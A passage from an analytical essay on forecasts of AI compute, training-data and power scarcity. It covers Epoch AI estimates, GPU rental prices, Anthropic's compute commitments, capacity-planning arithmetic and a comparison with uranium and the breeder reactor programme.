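The rack can do both at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace. They take equal time at 869 users. Above that, arithmetic is the limit, and the rack takes 1.5 × B milliseconds to produce 1,000 tokens for each of B users, or about 670,000 tokens a second in total. Real systems are less efficient, and Epoch AI reduced its estimate to 400,000 after adjusting the model to fit 111 test runs on real chips. At that rate, the world's roughly 27,000 racks of this type could produce 11 billion tokens a second. Adding the newer GB300 racks raises the total to 20 billion.

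Longer prompts sharply reduce this rate. The same chips produce 6 billion tokens a second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which is typical of a model working as a programming agent, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day would need. The total was 200 million tokens a second if each used as much as an average Meta employee, and 4 billion if each used as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. The upper figure is closer to a ceiling than a forecast, because it assumes that every engineer reaches a spending limit set by one rich company. Epoch AI based its estimate of demand growth on the number of tokens that Google and all providers together process, which has risen about tenfold a year. It expected supply to grow 3.4-fold.

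Extending both growth rates from the end of 2025 gives the following dates for demand to overtake supply.

| Prompt length, tokens | Supply, tokens a second | If demand started at 200 million | If demand started at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | Spring 2030 | Mid-2027 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | Early 2029 | Spring 2026 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Late 2026 | Already short |

Epoch AI concluded that a compute crunch was probably near, especially for agents that work with long prompts, but its ranges include dates more than four years apart. The estimate leaves out 60 per cent of the world's compute, and including all of it at the same efficiency would delay each date by about ten months. Supply for the most demanding work has also grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while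 raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

The tenfold growth in demand is the weakest part. The figure counts tokens from small and large models alike, so some of the growth may come from small models that need little compute. Prices also changed over the period, so it is hard to know how much people would have used at a constant price. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Since small models are improving quickly, those users might not notice any loss of quality.

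### What rental prices show

Companies rent out AI chips by the hour. If chips are scarce, rental prices should rise, so these prices are a more direct test of scarcity than estimates of demand.

| Chips | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $6.62 (second half of 2023) | $2.82 (spring 2026) | −57% |
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
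| Released from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
| Older | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

The H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and the others are median advertised prices from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so age alone should reduce an old chip's rental value by almost a quarter annually. At that rate, the H100's price should have fallen from $6.62 in late 2023 to about $3.40 by the spring of 2026. It fell further, which indicates that the extreme shortage after ChatGPT's release had eased.

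The rental price of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, about twice the $0.78 that their age would predict. Epoch AI also reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent in 2026. Prices for the newest chips rose even more steeply, but much of that rise probably reflects a change in which chips were on offer. Nvidia's B200, an expensive chip in that group, had barely reached the market in October 2024. The group also includes a consumer graphics card.

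The level of prices is uncertain too. SemiAnalysis also lists H100 rates of $2.65 to $3.30 for the second half of 2023, less than half of its own index for the same months. In September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the three largest cloud companies charged $6.88 to $14.24 an hour for AI chips, while specialist companies charged $1.99 to $6.79. Indices can also show different price paths. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* (2026), a guide that promotes one H100 index, compares it with a competitor's. Both ended May 2026 at about $2.63, but one had risen gradually, while the other had jumped to $3.20 and then fallen sharply.

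An advertised price also means little if nothing is available at that price. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares renting a large group of chips to buying illegal drugs. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI developers find chips, so it benefits from interest in the shortage. Even so, sold-out listings and the rising value of old chips are together good evidence that compute was scarce in 2026. They don't show how long the scarcity will last, since higher prices also encourage companies to build more.

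### Memory, packaging and electricity

New chips need fast memory, factories that can package the memory and processors together, and data centers with available power. Memory matters especially for serving users because it often limits how fast a model can generate text, as Epoch AI's calculation shows.

The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026, and shipments of phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 per cent. It also expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The memory shortage is real, but much of the burden falls on people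 who buy cheap phones. AI companies can still get memory by paying more than phone makers can afford.

Outbidding other buyers is harder for electricity, because a new site may have to wait for a grid connection. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency's November outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and companies will not build all of them.

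A rough calculation shows what this would mean for compute. Three-quarters of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts running constantly. OpenAI's disclosed figures work out at 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so the world's 16 million needed about 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Adding 44 would multiply AI's power supply by 3.4 in five years, or about 1.3 a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while computing capacity has doubled every seven, which implies that compute per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. Together these give

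1.3 × 1.4 ≈ 1.8

so the world's AI compute would grow by an average of about 1.8-fold a year to 2030, compared with roughly threefold in 2025. This mixes maximum capacity with average use, so it is only approximate. But if the agency is right, the physical limits would slow the growth of compute considerably without stopping it.

Some supply problems have eased quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers.

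### Scarcity made by export rules

Chinese developers face a shortage that governments have partly created. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the American government began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

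China has little computing power of its own to use if it loses access to foreign compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent to the United States. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign compute entirely.

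The rule changes who can use the world's chips without reducing their number, and it may leave slightly more for American companies. A government can also reverse it much faster than a manufacturer can build a chip factory. A forecast of scarcity for Chinese developers therefore depends mostly on politics.

### Do good models need less compute?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some of the most capable models of their time. The disclosure was the best evidence so far that outsiders had overestimated demand for training compute. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training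 with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated how much compute it used, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a short post about the disclosure, that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for some of the company's mid-sized models and lowered that estimate. *backslashN's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, so the company has not simply moved the work to an uncounted later stage.

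Kaplan's data also show how developers can improve a model without a larger first stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The company attributes the gains to reinforcement learning.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If training compute also grows 4.3-fold a year, the two together are worth

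6 × 4.3 ≈ 26

times as much compute each year, with slightly more than half of the progress (measured in doublings) coming from algorithms. Since the largest known run grew by only about 1.7-fold a year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the share from algorithms was recently closer to three-quarters. That fits Kaplan's view that they have dominated.

But a developer whose final training run is small can still need a lot of compute. Anthropic had at least a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of top speed, a million perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in a year, and a run of 10^26 is less than 1 per cent of that. Almost all of Anthropic's compute must therefore go to serving users, running experiments and training models that it doesn't release. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at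 nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan himself called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Why efficiency may not reduce demand

Researchers find better algorithms partly by testing ideas on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of this, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

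(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work that AI does. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each extra chip also becomes 1.46 times as useful, because there are more good ideas to test. A company with AI researchers therefore has more reason to buy compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli calculated that the share falls below half once the model allows for the extra compute that Anthropic would have wanted to buy. He argues that this result does not depend on the exponents, which are uncertain.

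Some improvements also work only in large models. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A developer that could not afford large runs would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small in practice, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress.

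Efficiency can also increase total use by making AI cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal and steam engines in 1865. Suppose the compute needed for a task falls by a factor of k, the price falls equally, and each 1 per cent cut in price raises the number of tasks by about e per cent. Total compute use then changes by a factor of

k^(e − 1)

With a sixfold gain in efficiency, compute use rises about 2.4-fold if e is 1.5, stays the same if e is 1, and falls by about 60 per cent if e is 0.5. So far, tokens of a given quality have become much cheaper while total compute use has kept growing. A high e would produce this pattern, but better models and new customers would also raise demand, and these figures can't separate the causes.

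In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how slower growth in compute would affect the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In their model, spending on compute funds both larger training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms. Compute and task length both grew exponentially at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, from which they derived that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halved, a task length that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they found that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability could arrive seven years later than they would if the past trend in task length continued.

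The steady trends are weak evidence for that rule, because anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would fit them too. The model also assumes that AI can't keep speeding up its own development without more compute. METR's finding makes that assumption less safe than it was in 2025, though if Tadepalli is right, more than half of Anthropic's acceleration still came from something other than AI, mainly extra compute.

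## How do shortage forecasts move AI investment?

AI developers sign contracts for compute years before they have customers for it, so most of their long-term commitments rest on forecasts. Their spending over the next year is much closer to their current revenue. The forecasts are mainly about demand, but fear of a shortage helps explain why developers sign now instead of buying compute as they need it.

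### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic offers the best evidence because it had to disclose its finances in detail before selling shares to the public. It published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. The first amendment listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The second listed a total of $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

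The table compares these commitments with Anthropic's sales. The figure for sales under contract comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and the breakdown of commitments comes from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | 67.8 |
| Sales under contract but not yet delivered, June 2026 | 10.8 |
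| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | 69.8 |
| All commitments | 895.4 |
| Part of the total that is conditional or that a party can end | 213.8 |

If signed orders drove the spending, the second row would be much larger. Anthropic has promised suppliers about $83 for every dollar that customers have promised Anthropic. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of its customers pay for what they use without committing to a fixed amount. But as Kahn points out, those customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, so Anthropic is relying on a forecast that they will stay and buy more.

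The commitments for the next year look much less speculative, since they are close to a year's revenue at the present rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, which would cover almost two years of payments at that level.

The second amendment expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall before the end of 2030. Taking out the $70.7 billion due in the first year leaves about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio, it would need

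$117 billion / 0.58 ≈ $200 billion

of revenue a year, about three times the present rate. That is a large increase, but third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

A Financial Times calculation, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026), is a much harder test. Anthropic would need revenue of $602 billion, presumably a year, to earn an after-tax return of 20 per cent on its commitments. The calculation applies that return to the whole $900.9 billion, though half of it falls due after 2030. Both tests show how heavily the plans depend on future growth.

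### The reasons companies give

In its prospectus, Anthropic gives two supply-related reasons for securing compute early. It calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute, might put their own AI products first. These three companies are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

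Anthropic had already paid extra because it had too little compute. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, about half of all its compute spending, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multiyear contracts. It named this short-term compute as one of the two main causes of its $567 million operating loss. So it signed long contracts in response to a price difference it could already see, as well as to a forecast.

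Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put more weight on present use. He said on the company's October earnings call that the number of customers paying for its Copilot assistant by usage had grown by more than 75 per cent in a quarter (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Revenue from its Azure cloud business rose 48 per cent in a year to $33.2 billion. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean 2026) describes all three large cloud companies as short of capacity that quarter.

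Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion in capital spending but spent $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Either late deliveries or smaller orders could explain the shortfall, so it alone is weak evidence about Microsoft's confidence in future demand.

The venture investor David Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly building to serve customers who were adopting AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had joined a "debt-fueled" push for new data centres. Anthropic's revenue was a little over $5 billion a year at the time. It has since grown about thirteenfold, so at least some of the demand that looked speculative then has materialised.

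### How a forecast becomes an order

Forecasts become harder to distinguish from orders further along the supply chain. Anthropic expects to need more compute and promises a cloud company a minimum payment. The cloud company can then record a firm order and buy chips, buildings and electricity to fill it. Its spending is based on an order that Anthropic placed because of a forecast.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the cloud capacity. The suppliers must deliver the capacity before Anthropic pays them.

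A few forecasts support most of the industry's orders. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed compute contracts and attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. The total includes optional amounts that buyers may never use. Even so, if these two companies have overestimated demand, many orders that seem separate to suppliers will prove too large for the same reason.

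Smaller suppliers are the most exposed. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the largest commitments from AI developers with the suppliers' yearly revenue. The commitments were 9.9 times yearly revenue at Oracle, 2,057 times at the power developer SB Energy and 3,133 times at Nscale, which builds AI data centres. Companies as small as SB Energy and Nscale have to borrow to build what they have sold, and lenders rely on the developers' contracts for repayment.

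Some arrangements let companies change course if the forecast changes. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, but after an initial period either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres through its Anthropic Direct programme. It secures sites and power early but waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This makes sense if power takes longer to obtain than chips, because Anthropic can then safely leave the decision about chips until later.

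### How much capacity should a company build?

A company that knows its forecast is uncertain still has to choose an amount. Suppose that each missing unit of compute loses it three times what an idle unit costs, because customers go to a competitor. The company should keep adding capacity while the expected gain from one more unit exceeds the expected loss. If p is the chance that it will need the extra unit, it stops when

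3 × p = 1 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 1/4. There is then a three-in-four chance that demand will turn out lower than capacity, so the company has built to the 75th percentile of its forecast. In general, if a missing unit costs m times as much as an idle one, the right percentile is

m / (m + 1)

The next table applies this to a forecast with a middle estimate of 100 units, a one-in-six chance of more than 200, and a one-in-six chance of less than 50.

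| Cost of a missing unit, compared with an idle one | Percentile | Units to build |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10th | 41 |
| Equal | 50th | 100 |
| Three times | 75th | 160 |
| Six times | 86th | 210 |

With a ratio of three to one, the company builds 160 units even though its best single guess for demand is 100. If demand is exactly 100, more than a third of its capacity stands idle, although nobody has made a mistake. The example assumes a wide but balanced forecast, with no optimism.

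Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the real ratio. In the second quarter it spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, so each dollar of compute brought in about $2.08. Being a dollar of compute short would have lost it $1.08 of profit before other costs, while a dollar of idle compute would have lost it $1. These losses are nearly equal, so the right percentile is the 52nd. At the third quarter's 58 cents, it falls to the 42nd.

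But much of that compute goes to research, which a company can postpone when customers need the chips. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. A cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue would justify building enough serving capacity to meet the 85th percentile of demand. The three-to-one ratio corresponds to 25 cents, which is plausible, but the accounts are not enough to establish it. They also omit the later sales that Anthropic would lose if a customer never came back.

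Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a much more cautious rule. EconoTimes reports that he told a conference in December 2025 that the company planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile. Taken literally, this implies that an idle unit costs nine times as much as a missing one. The simple calculation can't account for such a high ratio because it assumes that every idle unit costs the same, whereas for a company with large fixed payments, enough idle capacity means bankruptcy. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic must be able to pay its bills in that scenario, which would allow it to build more.

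Either way, the commitments were large despite the caution. Even the 10th percentile of a very optimistic forecast can be a large number, and Anthropic's shortage in the third quarter suggests that demand had exceeded the capacity it had arranged on long contracts.

Sensible decisions by each company can still add up to a glut. If ten companies each build enough capacity for the 75th percentile of forecast demand, and their demand depends on the same thing, such as how useful AI agents become, then in three cases out of four they will all have spare capacity. A company with idle chips can normally recover some of their cost by renting them to a competitor, but it can't in a general glut, because its competitors have idle chips too.

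The cost of a glut depends on how fast demand is growing. Suppose capacity is 160 units and demand is 100. If demand triples every year, it will catch up in about five months. At 20 per cent a year it will take two and a half years, and by then newer chips will have made much of the idle stock less valuable. Fast growth therefore hides overbuilding, and the losses appear when growth slows.

### Buying data before it runs out

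Spending on training data is much smaller, but some people expect it to grow in the same way. In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), the AI researcher Will Depue called for a data-collection effort as ambitious as OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. He estimated that AI developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data and predicted that they would spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

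His argument begins with a scarcity forecast. He writes that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and that developers will soon reach the limit. That figure matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which includes repeated use. He also expects developers to run short of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check.

Spending would have to almost double every year to grow from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years. Depue calls an increase of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but tenfold would give only $70 billion. He also argues that developers should spend similar amounts on data and compute because both are equally important, but equal importance doesn't justify equal spending. A baker needs both flour and salt but spends very little on salt. A developer should move money from compute to data only if another dollar would improve its models more when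 spent on data.

The current market is better evidence of what developers want. They license private data collections, pay specialists to write and mark examples, and buy simulated tasks for models to practise on. Depue also mentions Anthropic's project to scan books. Mercor, which supplies expert workers, is rumoured to have reached $2 billion in revenue three years after its founding. Depue credits focused data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity.

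Most of these purchases fill gaps that models already have. A company pays accountants to record how they close a firm's books because the web never contained that material, and it would have the same reason if public text were unlimited. IFP, a think tank, argues that such work brings incremental improvements at significant cost and on a limited scale. If so, the price of expert data could rise a long way before the quantity rises much.

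Other parts of Depue's proposal depend more clearly on a future shortage. He suggests that developers persuade important companies to stop deleting their records before anyone has agreed to buy those records, and that developers run some businesses at a loss to get the data. He also wants governments to treat data as a strategic asset, partly because China could organise collection on a national scale. China already has a public programme of this kind, which plans checked training sets in manufacturing, healthcare and other fields.

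### When a forecast changes the supply

A forecast of scarcity can turn out wrong because it prompts people to find more of the scarce resource. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast for training data is a partial example. The two 2023 studies that did most to push back its projected shortage date, on filtering web pages and on repeating text, both cited a possible shortage of good text as a reason for the research. The forecast was not the only cause, since web pages were cheaper than curated books and developers would have wanted better filters anyway.

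High prices can have a similar effect even if no one believes the forecast. A reader replying to Depue argued that companies would refuse to hand over valuable private data, which would push developers to build models that learn on the job from a customer's records without moving them. Developers would then need to collect less data.

The same reply describes how a forecast can also fulfil itself. According to the reply, many publishers who licensed their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they think the text is worth more. If owners hold back data because they expect it to become scarce, less of it will be for sale, and the expectation will seem correct.

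In compute, the risk comes from buyers who order early. Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units and ten companies need 9 each, so there is enough for everyone. If each company fears a shortage and orders 12 to be safe, suppliers receive orders for 120 and someone has to wait. The delay seems to confirm the fear, and the next year the companies order even earlier. Utilities did something similar in the 1970s, when they signed contracts for uranium to fuel reactors that many of them never finished.

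Some of the same conditions exist in AI. Long contracts take capacity off the market, and companies without them pay more for what is left, which gives them a reason to sign long contracts too. But short-term rentals usually cost more even when supply is plentiful, and buying early is hoarding only if the buyer leaves the capacity unused. The rising rental prices of older chips suggest that most owners were using them or renting them out.

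SpaceX owns chips and has its own model developer, xAI, to supply, yet it rented some of its capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5,028 million in the third quarter, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. High rents make hoarding expensive, because a company that leaves chips idle gives up the rent a competitor would pay for them.

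### Who gains from the forecasts?

Almost everyone who forecasts a shortage of compute has something to sell or money to raise. Developers need investors to believe in future demand, and chip makers and data-centre builders need developers to order ahead. On the day Anthropic's prospectus named Broadcom as its largest infrastructure partner, with $42 billion in potential financing, Broadcom's shares rose 3 per cent. Besides its technical argument, Depue's essay makes a case for investing in companies that supply data.

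These interests differ. On 25 October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that earn little outside AI data centres. He predicted that many smaller firms that rent out chips would fail. SpaceX competes with those firms but also earns money from rockets and satellites, so it would benefit if customers acted on his warning. Anthropic has a legal reason to stress its risks, because shareholders can sue a company that hid them.

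The AEC promoted the breeder and also judged the case for it. AI developers also estimate the need for their own projects, but their lenders and shareholders lose money if the estimates are wrong and can refuse to fund more. This check works only if investors can see the assumptions. Anthropic's filing shows many of them, while OpenAI, which AIStockWire counts as the larger buyer, has made no comparable public filing. Epoch AI sells neither chips nor text, and its errors are easier to find because it publishes its calculations and ranges.

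### The fall in AI shares

In the autumn of 2026 investors began to trust the demand forecasts less. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, compared with a figure of about $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier. That day CoreWeave's shares fell by 8 per cent, Oracle's by 6, Broadcom's and AMD's by 5 and Nvidia's by 3, according to intraday prices collected by Cape Fear Advisors.

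The stated reason for the lower figure was accounting. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI does not, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to compare the two. OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of business. If the report caused the falls, investors had been valuing chip makers and data-centre companies partly on a misunderstanding of one customer's revenue.

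A larger fall followed on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

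None of this proves that companies have overbuilt. Slower construction would leave less capacity, and higher borrowing costs reduce a data centre's value even if it is full. Idle chips, falling rents for new chips and cancelled contracts would be stronger evidence of overbuilding. In November, advertised rents for recent chips were well above their level two years earlier.

The fall could also affect how much gets built. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing and without it might deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. If lenders withdraw because they expect a glut, suppliers will build less, and a company that counted on cheap spare capacity may face a shortage.

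## Where does the comparison with uranium hold, and where does it fail?

People in AI often talk about training data as if it were a natural resource. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, compared the race for text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*. Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told O'Brien it was "kind of amazing" to be having "natural resource conversations about human-created data".

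In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that data was "the fossil fuel of AI" and that the world had reached "peak data", according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells*. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) still lists peak data among the limits on AI's growth, along with the cost of compute and the demand for energy.

Economists tend to stress that data, unlike oil or gold, is nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, explain that any number of people can use data at once without leaving less for anyone else. Rice is rival, because two people can't eat the same kilogram. So are computers, the paper's example of equipment that each worker needs separately. In this respect, the comparison with uranium holds for compute but not for data.

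Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the breeder programme with forecasts about AI. The closest work on uranium, an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is about arms control rather than scarcity. It discusses whether governments could track AI chips as they track nuclear material.

Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, offer a closer comparison on scarcity, but with oil. They write that only the easiest oil was worth extracting before the 1973 embargo, and that high prices later made difficult deposits profitable. They think AI is running out only of cheap data, and that developers will pay for undigitised archives, private records and recordings of people at work once models earn enough. They describe the "proven reserves" of such data as orders of magnitude larger than what developers have used. A geologist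 would call most of this data "resources" rather than "reserves", since nobody has shown that developers can turn it into useful training data at a stated cost.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 per cent of all data. OpenMined builds software for working with private data, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much a model could learn from them. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to about 1,350 trillion, and judged these amounts too small to prevent a shortage.

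### Seven points of comparison

| | Uranium | Training data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does use destroy it? | Yes | No, but repetition teaches less | The chip survives, but idle hours are lost |
| Can many use it at once? | No | Yes, if its owners allow it | No |
| Can people manufacture it? | No, but breeders make plutonium to replace it | Partly | Yes |
| Does a price reveal scarcity? | Yes, with distortions | Rarely | Yes, through rents |
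| Share of final cost | About 5 per cent for power from a new plant | Uncertain, but well below compute | 58 cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue |
| How long do substitutes take? | Decades | About a year for better filtering, unknown for expert knowledge | Algorithms improve continuously |
| Who loses if the forecast is wrong? | Mainly taxpayers | Developers and data suppliers | Shareholders, lenders and perhaps electricity customers |

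A reactor destroys the atoms it splits, so uranium use adds up over the years. In the AEC's model, the price in 2020 depended on every ton the country had used since 1970. Training leaves text intact, so ten developers can each train a model on the same 30 trillion tokens, and next year's models can use them again. If training consumed text, those ten developers would use 300 trillion tokens between them, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the whole stock. Instead, the date of a data shortage depends on the size of the largest training set, however many developers there are.

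A data shortage would also be milder. Once a country has burned its uranium, it needs another source of power. A developer that has used all the available text can train its next model on the same text, but can't give that model more. Oil production falls after its peak, whereas "peak data" would mean that the supply of text was growing too slowly. That supply is still growing, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, including text that search engines can't reach.

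Copying files doesn't remove the limit, though, because a model learns very little from a second copy of Wikipedia. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* suggests that Sutskever was thinking of the knowledge in the files, which copying doesn't increase.

Sharing matters most when companies hold different data. If ten companies each have 10 trillion tokens that the others lack, they can pool them, and each then has 100 trillion. In Jones and Tonetti's simplest model, a company's output is proportional to

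(data)^η × labour

where η measures how much data matters. If η were 0.1, tenfold data would raise each company's output by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26 per cent, without any more workers. Ten companies that pooled their chips would have no more chips than before.

Jones and Tonetti show that a firm may hoard its data because it fears that a competitor will use the data to replace it. Most developers can then be short of data even when plenty exists, much as American utilities went without foreign uranium while the AEC refused to enrich it.

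Data can also lose value through use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, give the example of test questions that leak into training sets, after which the test no longer measures ability. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) assumes, rather than finds from market prices, that contamination by machine-written text makes human text more valuable. Contamination is the closest data comes to depletion, and it affects new web pages much more than the old ones developers have already saved.

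What compute produces can also be shared, because a trained model is a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that once a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can use the model without paying to train it. Reactors produce nothing comparable, because customers use the electricity as it is generated.

#### Making more

Nobody can manufacture uranium, but seawater contains a vast amount. The World Nuclear Association cites research estimates that extracting it would cost about $300 a kilogram (2002) or $610 (2014), which is roughly $350 and $530 in 2007 dollars. A breeder that costs 25 per cent more to build than an ordinary reactor breaks even only when uranium reaches about $560 a kilogram, and the break-even price is higher once reprocessing costs are included. If the seawater estimates are right, extracting uranium from seawater was a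 cheaper fallback than the breeder.

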